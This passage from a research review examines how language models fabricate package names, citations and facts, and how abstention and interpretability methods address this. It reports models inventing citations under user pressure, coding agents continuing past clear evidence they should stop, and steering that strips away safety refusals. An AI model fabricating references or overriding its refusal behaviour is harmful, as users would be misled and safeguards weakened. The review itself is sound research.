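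In a further test, the user responded to the draft by saying that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o-mini then cited something outside the supplied set for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, compared with 2 of 24 for GPT-5.2. Only four of the citations were fabricated, so GPT-4o-mini was mostly citing real papers from memory.

The fact that two instructions conflict does not predict which one a model will follow. In *Depth and Autonomy*, GPT-5 was asked for 1 to 10 items but was also allowed to report no evidence, and it reported none in 49 of 50 runs. In Usman's test, most models followed a required form instead of an instruction not to infer sentiment. One difference is that GPT-5 was given exact words for reporting no evidence and could write them in its answer, whereas Usman's form had no field for such a statement. Permission may therefore need to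 come with both specific wording and a place to write it, but the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

### Gaps, errors and labels in code and references

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) comes closest to testing a factual-question instruction on code. Its prompt told code models to answer only if they were more than 95 percent confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", much like the threshold instruction of Kalai and colleagues. When asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. The paper reports the same tendency to write code rather than abstain in every model tested, but it gives no abstention rate, so the instruction may still have prevented some errors. The result also concerns faulty logic rather than invented names.

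They gave the model a way to decline that replaced the whole program. If the format explanation is right, a smaller replacement should work better, such as a line that raises an error with the message "package name not known". The user would keep the rest of the program, and Python would stop at the gap instead of trying to import an invented package. No published experiment appears to measure whether models use such an error when they cannot recall a name, or whether they use an "unverified" label on a reference. The only evidence on blank fields is Niimi's result with GPT-4.1, which gave false details in most records even though it was allowed to leave fields blank.

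However, an explicit option to abstain does change the behavior of coding agents, which are systems that edit and run code on their own. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. When the prompt told them to check first and abstain if the bug was gone, correct abstention rose from 65 to 80.5 percent in one case and from 60.5 to 88.5 percent in another. Asking them to reproduce the bug without offering the option was not enough. The agents could find out whether the bug was gone by running the code, so the experiment does not show that the option would help a model that cannot recall a name.

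Agents do not always stop when they find evidence of a problem. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks with added obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent found enough evidence to show this, yet in a third the agent continued until it had used up its budget. The researchers recommend building support for stopping into both the tool that hands a task back to a person and the agent's final report.

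A different approach takes the decision to abstain away from the model that writes the code. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates several programs, runs them on test cases and groups those that give the same outputs. In one version, it declines the task if no group is large enough. The model never has to write "I don't know", so neither the output format nor a demand for complete code prevents the system from abstaining, but the user gets none of the program when it does.

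Code models already leave many gaps without being told they may. In *Decalage* (2026), about 28 percent of the functions that small models wrote were stubs, which lack the necessary logic. Most were empty, while others had comments such as "in a real implementation". A stub does not necessarily mean that the model was unable to write the code, and an empty one gives the user no explanation. A test of marked gaps in code should therefore count how often the model leaves a gap where it could have written the right code.

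Readers can also overlook a gap marked by a placeholder. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, found two with unfilled placeholders. One gave the author as "Firstname Lastname". An error raised by a program is harder to miss than a placeholder in a reference list, if someone runs the code that raises it.

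## Explanations from the model's internal signals

Output formats and training examples may explain why a model doesn't act on a gap in its knowledge, but the model also has to detect the gap. Researchers study whether it does by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the activations change in the same way when a model lacks a person's birthday, a package name or a page number, a single mitigation could in principle work for all three.

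### One signal or several

If a model has a single internal signal for missing knowledge, training it to act on that signal should reduce fabrication in every type of output. If it has separate signals for people, software packages and papers, a mitigation that strengthens one would leave the others unchanged.

Mitigations could transfer poorly whether the model has one shared signal or separate ones, because a model with a shared signal might have learned to act on it only when answering questions. A detector trained on trivia could help distinguish these cases. If it also picked out invented package names, the model would have the signal in code but fail to use it. If it didn't, the signals might be separate, or the researchers might have looked in the wrong part of the model. Nobody appears to have published this test on invented packages or references. Kadavath and colleagues found that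 their predictor partly carried over from trivia to code, but they did not test whether it could detect invented names.

Most of the research uses three tools.

- A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts something about the text, such as whether an answer is right. It can pick up information that the model itself never uses.
- A steering vector, v, is a list of numbers that software adds to the activations, x, as the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the output changes, the direction of v affects behaviour.
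- A circuit is a set of connected parts of the model that together produce a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching parts off or strengthening them.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of missing knowledge in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

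The researchers first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. The best features distinguished known from unknown items of all four kinds. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

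These features also affected behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. Preventing the model from using that feature made it decline far less often than usual. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have said it did not know. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

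The steering was about twice the size of the activations, so it shows what the feature can do rather than how much it normally does. The removal test is better evidence that the model relies on this direction when it declines.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of the model without chat training, yet the same features controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that chat training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Further training might connect it to other behaviours, such as marking a gap in a program, but the researchers did not test this, and they caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts.

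They also found a second kind of feature, which is active just before the model answers. Among questions that an older Gemma chat model chose to answer, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2 percent, meaning that it ranked a right answer and a wrong one correctly about 73 percent of the time. Recognising a name and being unsure of an answer may therefore involve different signals even within factual questions, although the researchers used different methods and models to find them.

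In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features for being unable to answer appear to be active by default when a user makes a request. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, recognising the name activates features for known answers, which suppress the default features, and the model answers "Basketball". Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

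The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unknown names did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong to have an effect.

### One direction across subjects

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, tested whether a signal found in one subject works in others. They asked Llama 3 8B about real and made-up names in eight categories and recorded its activations just before the first word of each answer. They trained a classifier on one category to tell real names from made-up ones and tested it on the other seven.

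| Category used for training | Average accuracy on the other categories |
|---|---|
| Celebrities | 95.8% |
| Cultural topics | 94.6% |
| Proteins | 93.9% |
| Legal topics | 90.0% |
| English words | 89.0% |
| French words | 83.6% |
| Airports | 74.3% |
| Medical topics | 51.2% |

The classifier trained on medical questions did no better on other subjects than guessing, which would score 50 percent. But a classifier trained on the other subjects was right on 92.5 percent of the medical questions. The signal was therefore present in the medical questions, and training on them had failed to isolate it. The medical classifier reached only 75 percent even on medical questions. A classifier's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of separate signals, unless researchers also test transfer in the other direction.

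The signal depends on the task as well as the name, and seems to appear when a request calls for facts about the name. Ardoin and colleagues trained another classifier on requests that need no knowledge about the named person, such as asking for the last letter of "Marie Curie". It did little better than chance on the original questions. The signal might be weaker when a model treats a package name as one detail of a programming task, but this is an inference.

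The researchers also built a steering vector from the celebrity questions and applied it to every other category. Stronger steering away from invention made invented answers less common. The unsteered model listed symptoms of the nonexistent "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", while the steered model replied that the condition appeared to be fictional. Moderate steering left most answers about real names intact. Very strong steering made the model fail on real names and could make its text incoherent.

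Ardoin and colleagues replicated their main findings on three other models. This is good evidence of a shared signal across subjects, but the questions in every category were about a named thing, and none required the model to write code or supply a reference.

### A vector for hallucination as a trait

Anthropic's persona vector method (2025) treats hallucination as a character trait, as it does others such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains how to build the vector for hallucination.

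1. The model answers the same kinds of question under contrasting system prompts.
2. A judge model scores whether each response shows the trait and whether it is coherent, and the researchers filter the responses.
3. The vector is the average activation in responses with hallucinations minus the average in responses without them.

Subtracting the vector as the model writes suppresses the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead adds it to make hallucinations more common, so that researchers can estimate how often rare ones occur.

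The vector may capture a model's tendency to invent answers rather than gaps in its knowledge. A system prompt that strengthens this tendency could change the activations without changing what the model has learned. A vector for the tendency could plausibly transfer to code, where a model may write things it hasn't learned. But the vector might capture only the style of invented answers to the questions used to build it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether subtracting it reduces invented packages or references.

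### The decision to answer or abstain

A model's internal signals can mark a question as unanswerable even when the model goes on to answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models were given answerable questions and three kinds they should decline. The first kind had no known answer, such as questions about future events. The second came with a passage that lacked the answer, and the third needed several documents, one of which was missing.

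A model gives every possible next token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". The sign of the difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the models then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

On average, the margin favoured answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Even so, the answerable question had the higher margin in about 81 percent of comparisons with an unanswerable one. The models had useful information about which questions to decline, but did not always use it.

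To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate part of a model an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They chose settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the settings up, and separately all down, to see which parts resisted. The resulting circuit typically contained about 5 percent of a model's parts.

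According to Nguyen and colleagues, parts that promote answering act earlier in the model, while parts that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. These labels need some caution because the method sorts parts by whether they contribute more on answerable or unanswerable questions, not by whether they promote answering or abstention. When the researchers removed the parts labelled as promoting answers, the model switched from abstaining to answering (31.7 percent) far more often than from answering to abstaining (3.4 percent). They interpret this to mean that these parts help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

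Strengthening the models' abstention parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 29.6 to 19.7 percent. But it also raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0 to 41.5 percent, so the models abstained more often without getting better at judging when to abstain.

A classifier that used the circuit's activations made the right decision 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model's own margin, and reduced abstention on answerable questions from 32 to 13 percent. A classifier that used the same number of parts from outside the circuit was right only 69 percent of the time, so the useful information seems fairly concentrated in the circuit.

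The classifier also worked on two new sets of questions without retraining. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points on HotpotQA, where misleading passages replace the evidence, and by 9.1 points on SelfAware, which includes questions with no definite answer. These averages include two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Both new sets resemble questions used in training, so these results show transfer only between similar kinds of questions.

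All five sets involve question answering, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the closest parallel to forgetting a package name. Their method also reads the decision before the first word, but the model could mark a gap at many later points in a program or reference list, and an opening token such as `import` does not show whether the model knows the name that follows. The method would therefore need changes before it could be applied to code or citations.

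### Whether truth detectors carry over

Other researchers train probes to detect whether a statement or answer is true. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested error detectors on four models and ten datasets, and found that they carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. A detector trained on factual recall might therefore work on other factual questions but fail on a different kind of task. This early result supports the idea that models have separate internal signals of truth for different skills.

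*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) gives a geometric reason for poor transfer between tasks. The directions that separate right from wrong answers in different tasks were nearly at right angles, so movement along one gave almost no information about movement along another. Probes limited to a few activations also used almost entirely different ones for each task.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported much more favourable results, with probes that generalised well to statements in other logical forms and to question answering. It also found that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated.

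Part of the disagreement may come from researchers testing different layers of the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onward. In layers 4 to 10, however, it labelled almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Testing only an early layer would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about whether the signal transfers from testing a middle one.

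*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that work across all subjects and others that work only in one. It describes an earlier study in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent accuracy on new kinds of data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Its own results show that training on several subjects together can recover a general direction even when probes trained on one subject fail on another.

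A probe trained on several tasks can succeed on all of them even if the tasks share no signal. Suppose a right answer moves the activations one unit along direction A in trivia and one unit along a perpendicular direction B in code. A probe trained only on trivia would measure A and detect nothing in code, but a probe trained on both tasks could add the measurements along A and B and detect one unit in each task.

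The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants to detect errors, as long as the training data includes code and citations. It matters more for steering, because a vector along A would not directly change the reading along B. These probes detect whether a statement is true, which is not quite the same as whether the model lacks the knowledge to make it.

### Familiar names and false details

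A signal based on recognising names would be least useful when the name is real and the detail is invented. For example, when the Anthropic researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active in the Karpathy question, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline that question too.

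This is the closest evidence that the circuit for factual questions also affects citations, but it comes from a single request for one title, not from a reference list or a scholarly text with citations.

The same problem could explain some hallucinations in code. A model that relied on recognising names would get a strong familiarity signal from `json.loads`, even if it had not learned whether the function takes an `ignore_comments` argument. Similarly, a model could recognise the SimpleQA paper and still misdescribe its contents. These are inferences, since no study appears to have measured known-entity features during such errors.

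In the experiments on names, the user's question contained the unfamiliar name, so the model could react to it before answering. But when a model invents a package, as in `import securehashlib`, it produces the name itself, so a signal that responds to a completed name would arrive only after the name was in the program. The signal could still help if the model then read its own draft, which might be one reason that asking about each package separately worked fairly well for Li and Gao. No experiment has tested this explanation either.

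Behavioural evidence suggests that recognising a name is not enough to answer correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that broadly fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one out. In a version that tested recall by giving only the two names as options, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

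The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. The models often answered these questions correctly but still chose the wrong scientist. A signal for whether a model has information about each person or fact would not have flagged these errors, because the models had that information and failed to apply it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models follow whichever association was more common in training. But their mathematical account assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates, so it does not establish that training frequency caused the errors.

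Name recognition may also help explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested abstained more on fictional works than on obscure real ones.

### Overlap with refusing harmful requests

Models also refuse requests for safety reasons, for instance when a user asks how to make a weapon. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some parts of a model affect both these refusals and hallucination.

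They first trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. This gave them a direction for hallucination, and they steered the model the opposite way. The table shows how often the steered model gave unsafe responses to two sets of harmful requests, along with its accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Steering away from hallucination | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject | TruthfulQA accuracy |
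|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

At a strength of 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and the model remained mostly safe. Larger gains in accuracy came with a steep rise in unsafe responses. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe responses.

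To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the probability of a wrong answer fell compared with that of a right answer. They classed heads that mainly supported wrong answers as hallucination heads. They used the same method to identify heads that support refusing harmful requests, and found a notable overlap between the two groups.

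When the researchers suppressed the 20 most important overlapping heads and strengthened heads that do not support refusal, unsafe responses rose sharply. This confirms that the overlapping heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had selected them partly for that reason. Suppressing 20 refusal heads unrelated to hallucination might have had the same effect, so the test does not show that the overlap causes the trade-off.

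The proposed solution protects refusal during further training. It uses a sparse autoencoder to identify refusal features in the overlapping heads, then removes the part of each training update that would change those features. If an update has a component of 3 along the refusal direction and 4 at right angles to it, the method applies only the component of 4.

After ordinary training on commonsense questions with a small add-on, 2.9 percent of responses on AdvBench were unsafe, compared with 0.6 percent with the protection. Average accuracy on commonsense and related tasks was similar, at 76.4 percent without the protection and 75.1 percent with it. The protection made a much larger difference when a tenth of the training data was harmful examples, reducing unsafe responses from 55 to 4 percent.

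The protected model also scored higher than the original model on one version of TruthfulQA, at 36.5 percent compared with 34.8 percent. A gain this small could be due to chance, but the result at least suggests that protecting refusal need not make a model less truthful.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they admit ignorance. If some of the same heads also support "I don't know", training a model to give more correct answers could make it abstain less when it lacks the knowledge. A developer who trains a model to hallucinate less should therefore test separately whether it still refuses harmful requests and whether it still admits ignorance. Developers should run the same tests after safety training, because a model that learns to refuse more often may also withhold facts it knows.

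The same kind of protection could in principle preserve a model's ability to abstain while a developer trains it to write complete programs. The developer would first have to find the features that support abstention in code. If these differ from the ones for factual questions, protecting the features found with trivia questions would not stop the model from inventing packages.
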